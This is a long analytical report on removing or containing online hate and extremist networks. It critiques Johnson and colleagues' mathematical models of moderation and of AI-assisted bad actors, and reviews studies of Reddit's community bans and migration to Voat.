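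Extremism specialists who spoke to The GW Hatchet wanted a simpler approach. Vegas Tenold of the Anti-Defamation League said that platforms were extremely hesitant to remove hate speech for fear of being accused of censorship. If he was right, platforms had not yet enforced their existing rules thoroughly enough to show whether ordinary removal fails.

### The 2024 riots in the UK

Johnson's laboratory later applied the method to the riots of summer 2024, when crowds attacked mosques and asylum seekers' accommodation after a false rumour about a Muslim asylum seeker. John Drury of the University of Sussex counts about 29 disorderly events in 27 English towns and cities over seven days. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, concluded that activity on social media and messaging apps was clearly connected to the riots, but it relied on a small number of cases.

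*City riots fed by transnational and trans-topic web-of-influence* (2025) traces the online communities tied to Patriotic Alternative, a British white nationalist group that Mark Collett founded in 2019. The data run from 2020 until just before the riots. Three sets of national channels are at the centre, in the names of Collett, deputy leader Laura Towler and the organisation. They are surrounded by 20 local chapters, such as those for London and Yorkshire. The chapters pass material up to the national channels, which circulate it more widely and back to the chapters. Ten of the chapters use Telegram. The web also reaches foreign groups, including the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement, and channels about election fraud and vaccines.

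One link between this web and the violence is a neo-Nazi known as "Mr. AG", who advised rioters on arson and took part in a Patriotic Alternative gaming chat connected to the group's main Telegram channel. But the study does not compare cities that rioted with similar cities that did not, so it cannot show that a local chapter made a riot more likely. The version in *Applied Network Science*, *Transnational and trans-topic web-of-influence ahead of U.K. city riots* (2025), dropped the word "fed" from the title, and the researchers wrote that they do not claim causality.

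Alliance4Europe, in *The International Far-Right’s Impact on the UK Southport Riots*, analysed 11,051 messages from 1,496 chats and channels to see how far-right networks abroad had exploited the attack that set off the rumour. The Patriotic Alternative study does not match online activity to incidents at neighbourhood level, which *The 2024 Riots of Merseyside*, a separate project, lists as future work.

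The study also simulates deleting ten communities one by one, either Patriotic Alternative's national channels or communities chosen at random. Random deletion barely changed how well connected the network was. Deleting the national channels shrank the network's largest connected piece and lengthened the paths between the remaining communities.

This seems to contradict the 2019 advice to ban small communities first and to ban users at random, but the two simulations measure different things. The 2019 model let communities merge and regrow over time, and measured how large they became. The riots study deletes communities from a fixed map, so nobody opens a replacement channel or posts a new address. A network with three centres is bound to break up when they are removed, at least briefly. Whether it stays broken up depends on the regrouping that Johnson and colleagues had made central to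 their argument six years earlier.

Acting against the national channels would also be difficult in practice because they were on Telegram, Odysee, Gab and BitChute, which do little moderation. The researchers accept that the web is beyond the reach of any one government or platform. Instead of removal, they recommend that city authorities map the network together and bring users with different opinions into small anonymous discussions, possibly with AI running them at scale. This is similar to the 2019 proposals for working through users, but the evidence for it comes from other experiments, not from communities like these.

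Later work from the same laboratory also suggests that removal is less straightforward than it looks. *Adaptive link dynamics drive online hate networks and their mainstream influence* (2023) compared simulated deletion of hateful communities on every platform with deletion of the ordinary communities they link to. Deleting the hateful ones broke up the main connected network faster but left larger fragments, from which new activity could grow, and the researchers concluded that no strategy is best in every respect. *How hate spreads online and why it returns* (Xu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) presents a purely theoretical model in which steadily reducing the number of hateful communities can first stop new material from spreading and then, if the reduction continues, allow it to spread again.

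## Models of containing or removing AI-driven communities

After the release of ChatGPT, Johnson's laboratory turned to harmful communities that use AI. *Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields* (Johnson, Sear and Illari, 2024, *PNAS Nexus*) compared breaking these communities' links (containment) with removing the communities altogether. It builds on a map of human activity in which, according to the paper, AI was not yet widespread, so its conclusions about AI come from a mathematical model and a forecast.

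### A contest between two populations

*Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields* (Johnson, Sear and Illari, 2023), a preprint, maps harmful communities and the ordinary communities they link to across 13 platforms, although the university's press release gives the number as 23. Its test for a harmful community is nearly the same as that of the laboratory's 2021 map. The mapped communities have more than a billion members in total, but this counts a person once for every community they belong to, and many members have joined only an ordinary community that a harmful one links to.

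In the data, new links between harmful communities appear often and old ones occasionally vanish, perhaps because a moderator stepped in or the link dropped off the bottom of a feed. Clusters of linked communities therefore grow for a while and sometimes break up. The model represents this as a contest between S_B harmful communities that use AI and an opponent that the article calls an agency. The agency's strength, S_A, is also measured in communities, and both sides form clusters in the same way.

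At each step, the model picks two communities at random. Their clusters merge if the communities are on the same side and clash if they are on opposite sides. Large clusters are more likely to be involved because they contain more communities. The agency acts only on clusters it happens to meet and cannot search for targets.

### Containment and the 2.4 threshold

Under containment, a clash shatters the smaller cluster into single communities with no links. If the agency is stronger overall, its clusters are usually the larger ones, so the harmful clusters are the ones that break. The number of harmful clusters that contain *s* communities then settles at

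n(s) = C × s^(−α), where α = 2 + r² / (2r + 1) and r = S_A / S_B

C is a normalizing constant, and a larger α means that big clusters are rarer. α is 2.33 when the two sides are equally strong and 3 when the agency is 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times as strong as the other side.

Below that ratio, the standard deviation of cluster size is technically infinite, so clusters can grow to any size. The agency may break up a huge cluster and then see a bigger one form. Above the ratio, the standard deviation is finite, and Johnson and colleagues conclude that very large clusters become extremely rare. They also applied the formula to two groups of communities on their map, the harmful ones and a set that spreads distrust of vaccines and governments, and found an infinite standard deviation for both.

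The formula applies only to clusters above a minimum size, which the researchers took from simulations as 20 communities. It gives these shares:

| S_A ÷ S_B | α | Share of those clusters with at least 200 communities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.6% |
| 2.41 | 3.00 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.27 | 0.05% |

A real network has a limited number of communities, so its standard deviation is always finite and nothing abrupt happens when the ratio reaches 2.4. An agency that improves its ratio from 2 to 2.3 gains about as much as one that crosses 2.4.

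Containment also leaves every harmful community open. But George Washington University's *Predicting and Controlling Bad Actor AI Activity* (2024) summarises the policy as removing the bigger pockets of coordinated activity and tolerating small, isolated actors. That would mix containment with removal, and it is nearly the reverse of the laboratory's 2019 advice to ban small communities first.

### Why removal slows down

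Under removal, a clash eliminates the smaller cluster, as when a platform bans every community in it. The number of steps until no harmful community remains is

T = 2S_B + ½(S_A − S_B) × ln(S_B(S_A − S_B) / S_A)

With 900 communities on the agency's side and 100 harmful ones, this is 200 + 400 × ln(88.9), or about 1,995 steps. The table compares three ways of dividing a total strength of 1,000. Its middle columns use the chance of a clash at each step, 2S_A S_B / (S_A + S_B)².

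| Agency | Harmful communities | Steps to find the first | Steps to find the last | Total, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 2 | about 100 | about 1,290 |
| 900 | 100 | 6 | about 400 | about 1,995 |
| 950 | 50 | 11 | about 450 | about 1,840 |

The agency with 900 takes longer to eliminate 100 communities than the agency with 600 takes to eliminate 400. When few targets remain, most steps pick two parts of the agency, which merge and achieve nothing. Harmful clusters also shrink, which makes them harder to notice. Adding up the 900-to-100 case one clash at a time gives a slightly higher total of about 2,230 steps, more than half of them spent on the last ten communities. At 950 to 50, each target takes even longer to find, but there are half as many targets, so the total falls.

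The formula comes from *Anomalously slow attrition times for asymmetric populations with internal group dynamics* (Zhao, Bohorquez and colleagues, including Johnson, 2009), a physics paper about conflict in general. The paper compares the formula with the lengths of real wars. It matched recent wars, in which at least one side fought in loose, shifting groups, while simpler equations fitted older wars between rigid armies. Nobody has compared the formula with the time a platform takes to remove a network.

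The 2024 version also assumes that clusters never scatter on their own. In the 2009 paper, groups may scatter when they sense danger, and the model matched recent wars best when each group it picked had a 70% chance of scattering. Putting that figure into the formula multiplies every time in the table by about 3.3. A harmful network that scatters as soon as moderators take an interest would be much harder to remove.

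Some of the slowing comes from the way the model measures time. When the harmful side stays at 100 communities and the agency grows from 200 to 900, T rises about fivefold, from about 400 steps to 1,995. But each step is one random pick from all the communities, and a larger agency would make more picks per day. Measured in rounds, in which each community is picked once on average, the time rises only from 1.3 to 2.0. Zhao and colleagues maintain that the effect is more than dilution, because opposing groups look for each other at every step. The slowing does occur in the model, but it is a poor reason for a platform to keep its moderation team small.

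Johnson and colleagues suggest that containment may be the better choice overall, because removal takes longer as targets shrink and more people would call it censorship. They leave the decision to each agency.

### What the agency's strength means

To use the threshold, a platform would have to measure S_A, but it is hard to say what to count. The 2024 article gives the example of communities that support whatever the harmful ones attack, and the preprint adds platform moderators with AI-detection software. Anti-hate communities can be counted in the same units as harmful ones, so there could be 2.4 times as many of them. But a volunteer group cannot delete another group's links or ban its members, and both policies depend on those powers. Moderators have those powers, but they are individuals rather than communities, so the ratio has no clear meaning for them.

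The model therefore assumes that the agency has a platform's powers but only a volunteer's knowledge. Facebook can search its whole site for a banned group's name or logo, so the last few communities on Facebook are easier to find than the model assumes. But Facebook has no power over Telegram, and no single agency has power over all 13 platforms.

In the removal formula, each clash shrinks both sides by about one community, so an agency that starts with 900 and eliminates 100 finishes with 800. *Internal network dynamics prolong a losing battle* (Zhao, Bohorquez and colleagues, 2009), which presents an earlier version, allows the losses to be of strength or willpower. That could describe volunteers who tire of arguing with extremists, but a company doesn't lose its moderators when it closes a forum.

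The 2009 papers also add a third population, peacekeepers, who block fights and pacify both sides. One block of 100 peacekeepers shortened the conflict, while 100 separate peacekeepers prolonged it, especially when the two sides were evenly matched. Each separate peacekeeper was too small to pacify a cluster and only delayed the next fight. If something similar holds online, scattered volunteers would do less than the same people working as a team.

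### The forecast of daily attacks by mid-2024

Johnson and colleagues also predicted when harmful AI activity would become a daily event. They used a progress curve, which describes how people get faster at a task as they repeat it:

τ_n = τ_1 × n^(−β)

Here τ_1 is the first gap between events, τ_n is the gap after *n* events, and β sets how quickly the gaps shrink. *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011) fitted this curve to the days on which insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq killed coalition soldiers. The Red Queen is an idea from evolutionary biology that rivals must keep adapting just to hold their position. In the simplest version of the theory, the insurgents' advantage is equally likely to rise or fall after each event. After *n* events it has typically drifted by about the square root of *n*, and attacks speed up in proportion, so β is 0.5.

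There was no record of AI attacks to fit, so the researchers used two older cases that they considered technologically similar: a series of attacks by automated trading algorithms on US financial markets in 2008, and Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure in 2013. They settled on log β ≈ 2 and log τ_1 ≈ 2, and added that the second figure, about 100 days, also matched the time between ChatGPT's launch and the next wave of similar products. This is weak support, since a product launch is not an attack. They concluded that attacks would occur almost daily by mid-2024, before the US election, and called the estimates "obviously crude".

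The result depends heavily on β. Taken literally, log β ≈ 2 means that β is about 100, and the second gap would last far less than a second. If β itself was meant to be 2, the first three gaps are 100, 25 and 11 days, and the gap shrinks to one day at the tenth event. The table shows the gaps for other values of β, with the same first gap of 100 days.

| β | Events until the gap is one day | Time that takes |
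|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 54 years |
| 1 | 100 | 17 months |
| 2 | 10 | 5 months |

*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019), which reviews models of this kind, puts the Red Queen exponent between 0 and 1. It cannot exceed 1 because the advantage cannot grow faster than it would if every coin toss came up the same way. Neither reading of the 2024 estimate is in that range. The start date also matters, but the article does not give one. The preprint used the same two estimates and arrived at "early 2024".

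The forecast is difficult to check because the article does not define an attack. If a single harmful post written by AI counts, attacks were almost certainly daily before 2024. If an attack has to be a coordinated campaign that reaches many people, the evidence is weaker. The Russian network of AI personas that US authorities exposed in July 2024 was large enough to post every day. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. That figure includes scams and hacking, and covers only people who used OpenAI's products and got caught.

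Reviews of the 2024 elections mostly assessed influence, which the forecast did not measure, although the university's press release warned that daily activity could affect results. The Munich Security Conference found that, through September 2024, AI tactics in disinformation campaigns were both less common and less effective than most people had expected. Euronews (2025) reached a similar conclusion after the year's votes. A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) reported that AI-made disinformation had spread widely but had no substantial destabilising effect on democracy, for reasons that were unclear. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *The apocalypse that wasn’t*, found AI everywhere in the elections, with deepfakes and misinformation only part of the picture. These reviews, none of which counted events per day, suggest that the activity was common by the end of 2024 and did much less damage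 than the forecast led people to fear.

The article's prediction about tools has been less accurate. It predicted that harmful communities would prefer basic models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, because GPT-2 runs on a laptop and has no safety filter. As evidence, it presented a GPT-2 post that was hard to tell apart from a real post by a community that distrusts vaccines and governments. It also showed that putting the word "distrust" in a prompt made GPT-2 more likely to name America, Russia or China next. But the people OpenAI banned were using its filtered products, mostly to speed up work they already did, and the makers of jihadist videos on TikTok used ordinary consumer apps. Filters seem to have deterred harmful users less than the researchers assumed.

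### How banning more communities could revive the spread

The 2024 model counts clusters but does not track what passes through them. Xu and colleagues (2026), including Johnson, add this in a model of 10,000 communities, some hateful and the rest ordinary. The only ordinary communities included are those with some connection to hateful ones. Communities join into clusters at random. Moderators occasionally notice a cluster and break it up completely, and they are more likely to notice larger ones.

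Once the clusters have settled into a steady pattern, one hateful community receives a new piece of content, which then spreads as a disease does in a standard epidemic model. At each step, a community that has the content passes it to any other community in the same cluster with probability β (a different β from the one in the progress curve). It also loses interest with probability γ, after which it never passes the content on again.

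The content spreads through the whole system if each community passes it to more than one other on average. The simpler of the researchers' two approximations gives this reproduction number as roughly

R = (v_c / v_f) × (β / γ) × [1 − 2(1 − F) × p(1 − p)]

Here *p* is the hateful share of all communities, v_c is the chance that two clusters of the same kind merge, and v_f is the chance that a cluster breaks up. F measures how easily the two kinds link to each other. At F = 1 they link as readily as communities of the same kind do, and at F = 0 they never link. With the values the researchers use in one example (v_c = 0.32, v_f = 0.025, β = 0.005, γ = 0.05 and F = 0.2), R changes as follows:

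| Hateful share of communities | R | Does the content spread? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.10 | Yes |
| 70% | 0.85 | No |
| 50% | 0.77 | No |
| 30% | 0.85 | No |
| 10% | 1.10 | Yes |

A platform that steadily bans hateful communities would move down this table. The spread would stop at about 84%, and the policy would appear to be working, but the spread would start again at about 16%. Physicists call this re-entrant behaviour because the system returns to a state it had left. The more detailed approximation puts the boundaries elsewhere, and near a boundary the spread continues in some simulation runs and dies out in others.

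Xu and colleagues explain this pattern by cluster size. When most communities are hateful, they form big clusters of their own. When few are, they sit inside big clusters of ordinary communities, which carry their content. In between, neither kind is numerous enough to form lasting clusters.

This depends on an odd feature of the model. Every community looks for partners at random in the whole population, and attempts to link hateful and ordinary communities mostly fail. When there are many hateful communities, many of the ordinary communities' attempts go to them, so banning them lets the ordinary ones link to each other more. It is hard to see why parenting groups, for example, would link to one another less because there are more hate groups elsewhere.

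The researchers' second version of the model supports this doubt. In it, ordinary communities form fewer links with everybody, including one another, and spreading falls with the hateful share without a later rebound. Whether more bans could backfire therefore depends on how often ordinary communities near the hateful ones link to one another, which researchers could count.

### Digital vaccination

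A third version makes ordinary communities more resistant, for instance because a platform has posted accurate information or friendly counter-messages there first. Xu and colleagues call this digital vaccination and say that Meta has already tried it on Facebook pages. A vaccinated community catches the content with probability φβ instead of β, so φ = 0 is a perfect vaccine and φ = 1 a useless one. To stop the spread, the vaccinated share of all communities must be at least

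(1 − 1/R) / (1 − φ)

where R is the reproduction number without the vaccine. If R is 1.25 and the vaccine works half the time, 40% of communities need it. If R is 2, all of them do, including the hateful ones, which are unlikely to welcome counter-messages.

The researchers warn that vaccinating one group or platform can push harmful material towards another. They also report that giving every ordinary community a half-effective vaccine changed the shape of the region where content spreads but hardly reduced its size. However, they also raised β from 0.005 to 0.008, so the comparison doesn't isolate the vaccine's effect. The result is more encouraging if β stays at 0.005. By the formula, the spread then no longer returns at low hateful shares once ordinary communities are about 22% less likely than hateful ones to catch the content. Many parenting groups are probably at least that resistant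 without intervention, although nobody has measured this.

The model's predictions have not had a full empirical test. Xu and colleagues compare its curves with data on antisemitic posts about COVID-19 from early in the pandemic, when such content rose and fell on each platform, and suggest that the pattern may reflect re-entrant behaviour. But the version they used gives both kinds of community identical settings, which makes F equal to 1, so R does not depend on the hateful share. The curves therefore show that the model can reproduce a rise and fall over time, but not that banning more communities revives the spread. Xu and colleagues leave detailed comparison with data to later work, and say that the exact thresholds would have to be measured in each case.

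### Links that are not random

In both models, clusters merge at random. Xu and colleagues accept that real communities probably link to others with shared characteristics, but they leave this out to keep the mathematics manageable. Their main evidence that this simplification does little harm is that random merging with occasional break-ups produces cluster sizes that follow a power law with an exponent of 5/2, and studies of online support for Islamic State have found about the same exponent.

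That match is not very informative. *Modelling conflicts with cluster dynamics on networks* (2010) points out that the basic model always produces 5/2, whereas the exponents in data on wars and terrorism vary with the type of conflict, the place and the period. The paper also questions whether complete break-up suits conflicts, though Xu and colleagues reply that partial break-up gives similar results if the pieces are small. The 2024 containment formula also gives 5/2 when the agency is 1.37 times as strong as the harmful side, so a researcher cannot tell from a measured exponent of 5/2 whether an agency is having any effect.

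Johnson's group checked its maps by adding and removing communities and links at random, and the overall picture stayed the same. This shows that some errors in the maps don't matter much, but not that links form at random, and the group's own data suggest they don't. According to *Adaptive link dynamics drive online hate networks and their mainstream influence*, links appear in waves across many smaller platforms, which helps hate networks get around moderation. If communities build new links where moderators are weakest, a cluster that an agency has just broken up would probably re-form faster than a random model predicts, and on a platform where the agency has less power.

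### When AI can supply new communities

The removal formula starts with a fixed number of harmful communities and counts down. Zhao and colleagues assumed no appreciable replenishment, and reported that slow recruitment leaves their main findings unchanged. That may be reasonable for human groups, which need time to attract members. AI could make replacement much quicker. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) write that generative tools can increase the output of propaganda without making it less credible. The argument that follows is this report's own, and none of the papers tests it.

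In the removal formula, the agency eliminates at most one community every two steps, and it reaches that rate only when the two sides are equal. If the agency keeps a constant strength of 800 and a new harmful community opens every ten steps, the harmful side shrinks to about 45 communities, where removals balance arrivals. It stays there, so T becomes infinite. If more than one community opens every two steps, the harmful side grows however strong the agency is.

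Containment deteriorates more gradually than removal. An agency of 1,000 facing 400 harmful communities has a ratio of 2.5, just above the threshold. If AI doubles the harmful side to 800, the ratio falls to 1.25, and the share of clusters with at least 200 communities rises from 0.9% to 3.6%. The agency would do worse but would still break up most large clusters. If AI makes harmful communities easier to create, the case for containment over removal therefore becomes stronger, at least within the model.

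However, the model counts every community equally, whether it has a million members or none. Software can open a thousand Telegram channels in an afternoon. If nobody reads them, S_B rises by a thousand but the harm hardly changes. S_B would be more useful if it counted the real people each community reaches, a number that AI cannot increase as easily.

Mass production also helps the defender in a way the model leaves out. Communities that one operator creates with the same software are likely to share technical traces, such as internet addresses or posting times. A platform that finds those traces can close hundreds of communities at once, while the removal formula assumes that the agency eliminates about one at a time.

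## Reddit's community bans and the move to Voat

The removal formula assumes that a banned community is gone for good. Researchers can test this assumption with Reddit's bans because Reddit closed forums but left their members' accounts open, so what the same people wrote on the rest of the site could be followed. Many members also joined Voat, whose archive survives. This field evidence dates from before generative AI was widespread.

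### The bans and quarantines

Reddit used bans and quarantines, which Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* A ban deletes a subreddit and makes all its posts inaccessible. A quarantine keeps the subreddit running but hides it from feeds, search and recommendations, and requires visitors to log in and click through a warning.

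| Date | Measure | Communities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2015 | Ban | r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed photographs of overweight people |
| 1 August 2015 | Ban | r/CoonTown, a racist forum about Black Americans |
| 23 November 2016 | Ban | r/pizzagate, a conspiracy forum |
| 7 November 2017 | Ban | r/incels |
| 12 September 2018 | Ban | r/GreatAwakening and other QAnon forums |
| 27 September 2018 | Quarantine | r/Braincels, r/TheRedPill and r/CringeAnarchy |
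| 25 April 2019 | Ban | r/CringeAnarchy |
| 1 October 2019 | Ban | r/Braincels |
| 31 January 2020 | Quarantine | r/MGTOW ("Men Going Their Own Way") |
| 29 June 2020 | Ban | About 2,000 subreddits, including r/The_Donald |

QAnon is a conspiracy theory that a secret cabal of powerful cannibals and paedophiles is plotting against Donald Trump. After Reddit banned r/incels, r/Braincels became popular, so at least one banned community came back on Reddit itself and lasted almost two years.

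Reddit imposed the 2015 bans under a new anti-harassment policy. The 2020 bans, known as the Great Ban, followed the protests over the killing of George Floyd, during which moderators of some of the largest subreddits called on the company to act. Reddit changed its rules to forbid hateful content and closed the forums the same day.

### Voat

Voat looked and worked much like Reddit. *I Can't Keep It Up* (Mekacher and Papasavva, 2022) traces its history. Atif Colo started it in April 2014 as a hobby project, and Justin Chastain later joined as co-founder. They advertised it as a home for free speech. Users needed only a name and a password to register, but they couldn't start a discussion until their comments had earned ten more upvotes than downvotes. Over Voat's lifetime, about 113,000 known users wrote 18.6 million posts and comments.

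The first large wave of newcomers, in June 2015, overloaded Voat. Later that month its web host cancelled its contract over illegal and abusive content, and PayPal froze its payments. Voat closed four forums, two of which hosted sexualised images of minors, then moved to another host and took donations in cryptocurrency. New users kept arriving after Reddit's bans. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (2020), a study of QAnon on Voat, reports that about 2,300 of the users examined, or 17.6%, had registered in September 2018.

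### The 2015 bans on Reddit

Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, studied everyone who had posted at least five times in r/fatpeoplehate (22,211 people) or r/CoonTown (3,347). For comparison, they paired each member with someone from 200 other subreddits that these members also used, matching them on account age, number of posts and score from other users' votes.

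After the ban, 21.2% of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10.5% of matched users. The gap was smaller for r/CoonTown, at 19.3% against 15.7%, but its members deleted their accounts much more often (21.3% against 13.4%). Members who stayed posted about as much as their matched users did.

To measure hate speech, the researchers extracted words that were unusually common in the two forums and kept those used mostly as hate speech, 18 for one forum and 23 for the other. Members' use of these words fell by at least 80%, while the matched users showed no such drop. The result for r/CoonTown was weaker with a broader list that included words that are not always hateful, as the gap between its members and their matches narrowed by 59%.

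Some of this drop is automatic. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) point out in *Can hate speech be banned online?* that the earlier study counted posts in the banned forums. Members' "before" figures therefore include the forums where they used these words most.

After Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown, Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,201 other subreddits where former r/fatpeoplehate members at least doubled their posting, and 275 where former r/CoonTown members did. Hate speech in these subreddits did not rise significantly among either the arrivals or the regulars. Members also opened replacements, such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit banned them or they died out within weeks.

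### The Great Ban of 2020

Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Ban*, examined the 15 most popular subreddits in the 2020 round of bans. They selected the 16,828 people who had commented in one of them every month from December 2019 to March 2020. They compared what these people wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban, so the automatic drop does not affect their figures. Software scored each comment's toxicity from 0 to 1.

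Before the analysis, the researchers removed 741 automated accounts, which they recognised because each had posted two or more comments at exactly the same moment. An account run by a language model could easily avoid this, so the filter would probably miss many AI personas today.

*Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) added a control group, which the first version of the study lacked, of about 17,000 regulars of r/askreddit, r/worldnews and r/politics. Of the banned forums' regulars, 15.6% did not comment on Reddit in the seven months after the ban, compared with about 2% of the control group. Those who left had been more toxic than those who stayed, with average toxicity scores of 0.167 and 0.147.

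Among those who stayed, average toxicity fell 4.1%, from 0.147 to 0.141, while the control group's score barely changed. The first version reported a larger fall, 6.6%, mostly because it used medians. Either way, the effect on those who stayed is small, and the departures probably did more to reduce toxicity on Reddit.

The average does not show that about 5% of those who stayed got worse, raising their scores by more than 0.1. The researchers describe this as an increase of over 70%, but that is relative to the group's average. For somebody who started at 0.3, a rise of 0.1 would be an increase of only a third. Changes of more than 0.25 in either direction affected 0.13% to 0.22% of regulars in the control subreddits and almost 6% in r/gendercritical, a feminist forum hostile to transgender people. Among people with changes this large, increases clearly outweighed decreases in 11 of the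 15 banned forums.

Someone who writes only a few comments after a ban can have an extreme average toxicity by chance, but Cima and colleagues still found users who became much more toxic when they kept only those with steady, substantial activity. Most of these users did not post much more than before. This looks like a real but limited backlash on Reddit. The data do not cover what people who left Reddit wrote elsewhere.

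Di Lizia and Shevchenko studied the same ban using nearly every Reddit comment from 2020. They reconstructed a list of 112 banned forums and identified about 189,000 people who had commented in them between January and March. After the ban, these people used about 20% fewer slurs on the rest of Reddit. Their slur use also fell relative to other users in the same discussions, so the drop did not come only from moving to politer forums.

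Unlike Cima and colleagues, they found no extra departures, but the two studies counted different people. Cima and colleagues followed a small group of regulars, and the 2,577 who left would make up only 1.4% of the 189,000. Casual users leave Reddit all the time, so a loss of that size could easily go undetected among their departures.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko also checked whether the banned groups had re-formed elsewhere on Reddit by measuring how often their members replied to one another. These replies jumped in the week after the ban, probably because people were discussing it, but showed no lasting increase. The most involved members commented roughly 5% to 10% more on the rest of Reddit. The increase came from members of left-wing forums, who wrote about 15% more, while members of right-wing forums showed no change. The researchers suggest that left-wing members could more easily find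 a substitute on Reddit.

### A forum for people who want to leave

A ban may prompt some members to quit the movement. Russo and colleagues looked for this in r/exredpill, where people support one another in leaving the "manosphere", a loose collection of anti-feminist movements. They compared its activity over 120 days with a forecast based on 48 subreddits whose users were similar in age, gender and politics.

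Activity in r/exredpill rose by 88.4% after Reddit banned r/Braincels and by 64.5% after it banned r/MGTOW in August 2021. The quarantines had no clear effect. The number of newcomers also rose, and the new activity seems to have been sincere. Two of the researchers read 200 comments by newcomers and former manosphere members and found that 94% neither promoted manosphere ideas nor attacked the forum.

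Very few of the newcomers are known to have come from the banned groups. The bans brought an estimated 46 extra people from r/Braincels, which had about 50,000 users in the dataset, and 21 from r/MGTOW, which had about 122,000. Russo and colleagues call these estimates a lower bound because they exclude people who only read or who return under a new name. Still, the evidence that bans led people out of these movements covers only dozens of members, and nobody checked whether those people changed their minds for good.

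### Why QAnon followers moved more often

Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, compared the members of r/GreatAwakening and r/fatpeoplehate. (They date both bans a few days differently from most other researchers, which hardly matters over the six months they study.)

The researchers needed three figures for each forum. The first was the number of people who had posted there in the six months before the ban, which was 24,569 for r/GreatAwakening and 70,739 for r/fatpeoplehate. The second was how many of these people still posted anywhere on Reddit after the ban. The third was how many had joined Voat. They estimated this by counting new users in the Voat forum of the same name and subtracting the number that would normally have joined, which gave 12,049 arrivals from r/GreatAwakening and 13,342 from r/fatpeoplehate.

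To estimate how many people arriving on Voat had left Reddit, researchers looked at those with the same username on both sites. Of the 1,315 from r/GreatAwakening, 59% still used Reddit, as did 80% of the 2,596 from r/fatpeoplehate. Applying those shares to all arrivals gives the following estimates.

| What members did after the ban | r/GreatAwakening | r/fatpeoplehate |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit, did not join Voat | 29% | 65% |
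| Used both sites | 29% | 15% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 20% | 4% |
| Left Reddit, did not join Voat | 22% | 16% |

The estimate assumes that all the extra arrivals came from the banned subreddit. That is doubtful for r/GreatAwakening, because Reddit closed other QAnon forums at about the same time and their members probably went to the same place. Even if only half the arrivals came from r/GreatAwakening, about 10% of its members would have moved completely, more than twice the share for r/fatpeoplehate.

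People with matching usernames on both sites were generally less active on Voat than they had been on Reddit. The most active 1% of the QAnon followers who left Reddit were an exception, and Monti and colleagues credit a few such "zealots" with most of the new forum's growth. Former members of r/fatpeoplehate were less likely to move than QAnon followers, but toxicity increased among those who moved from either group. The average share of toxic messages rose from 28% to 36% among QAnon followers and from 25% to 35% among former members of r/fatpeoplehate.

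Monti and colleagues explain the difference by what each group meant to its members. QAnon followers studied and added to a story together, which became part of how they saw themselves. For many members of r/fatpeoplehate, mocking strangers was a pastime. The researchers tested this by linking any two people who had commented on the same post. On Voat, 16.7% of the links from r/GreatAwakening reappeared, far more than if the same people had commented on posts at random. Only 9.4% of the links from r/fatpeoplehate reappeared, about what chance would produce.

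The two bans happened three years apart, which complicates this explanation. In June 2015 Voat was tiny and kept crashing. By September 2018 it was larger and already had QAnon forums, so followers had somewhere to go. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* reports 180 posts and comments in the Voat counterpart of r/fatpeoplehate in the 90 days before each ban, compared with 3,727 in that of r/GreatAwakening. A comparison of two communities cannot separate the effect of shared belief from the effect of having an established forum to move to.

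The 2020 ban closed many forums on one day, which removes the difference in timing. These departure rates follow from the counts that Cima and colleagues give:

| Banned forum | Regulars who also used other subreddits | Left Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| r/gendercritical (feminist, hostile to transgender people) | 1,039 | 32% |
| r/debatealtright (far right) | 476 | 31% |
| r/The_Donald (supporters of Trump) | 4,132 | 24% |
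| r/darkhumorandmemes (offensive jokes) | 1,617 | 14% |
| r/ChapoTrapHouse (far left) | 9,205 | 10% |

Members of the joke forum mostly stayed, which fits the idea that people leave when the community matters to them. r/ChapoTrapHouse does not fit, because it was strongly political yet lost the smallest share of members among the five communities. Its members probably had other left-wing subreddits to go to, as Di Lizia and Shevchenko's results suggest. Shared belief seems to matter most when members cannot find a substitute on the old platform but can find one elsewhere. This inference draws on several studies, none of which tested it. The table also does not show whether those who left regrouped anywhere.

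The timing of a ban therefore matters as well as its target. Closing a conspiracy forum before its members have another place to gather should scatter more of them than closing it afterwards. The platform can also limit regrouping on its own site by removing copies of the banned forum early, as Reddit did in 2015.

### What posts about moving can show

*Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* shows that counting posts in which people say they have moved is a convenient but potentially very misleading way to measure migration. The study follows the Voat counterparts of several banned subreddits for 90 days before and after each ban. A person read 609 posts and comments to estimate what share of the total talked about moving between platforms. The last column below gives those shares multiplied by the totals.

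| Community | Voat posts and comments, before → after | Share about moving | Approximate number about moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate | 180 → 46,750 | 3.81% → 0.56% | 7 → 262 |
| r/GreatAwakening | 3,727 → 36,051 | 0.11% → 0.43% | 4 → 155 |
| r/CringeAnarchy | 369 → 2,048 | 6.33% → 0.81% | 23 → 17 |

For r/fatpeoplehate, the number of posts about moving rose, but their share fell because overall activity grew much faster. The share alone is therefore a misleading measure of interest in moving during this influx, which was the largest. For r/GreatAwakening, the share rose so little that the increase could be due to chance, although activity grew almost tenfold.

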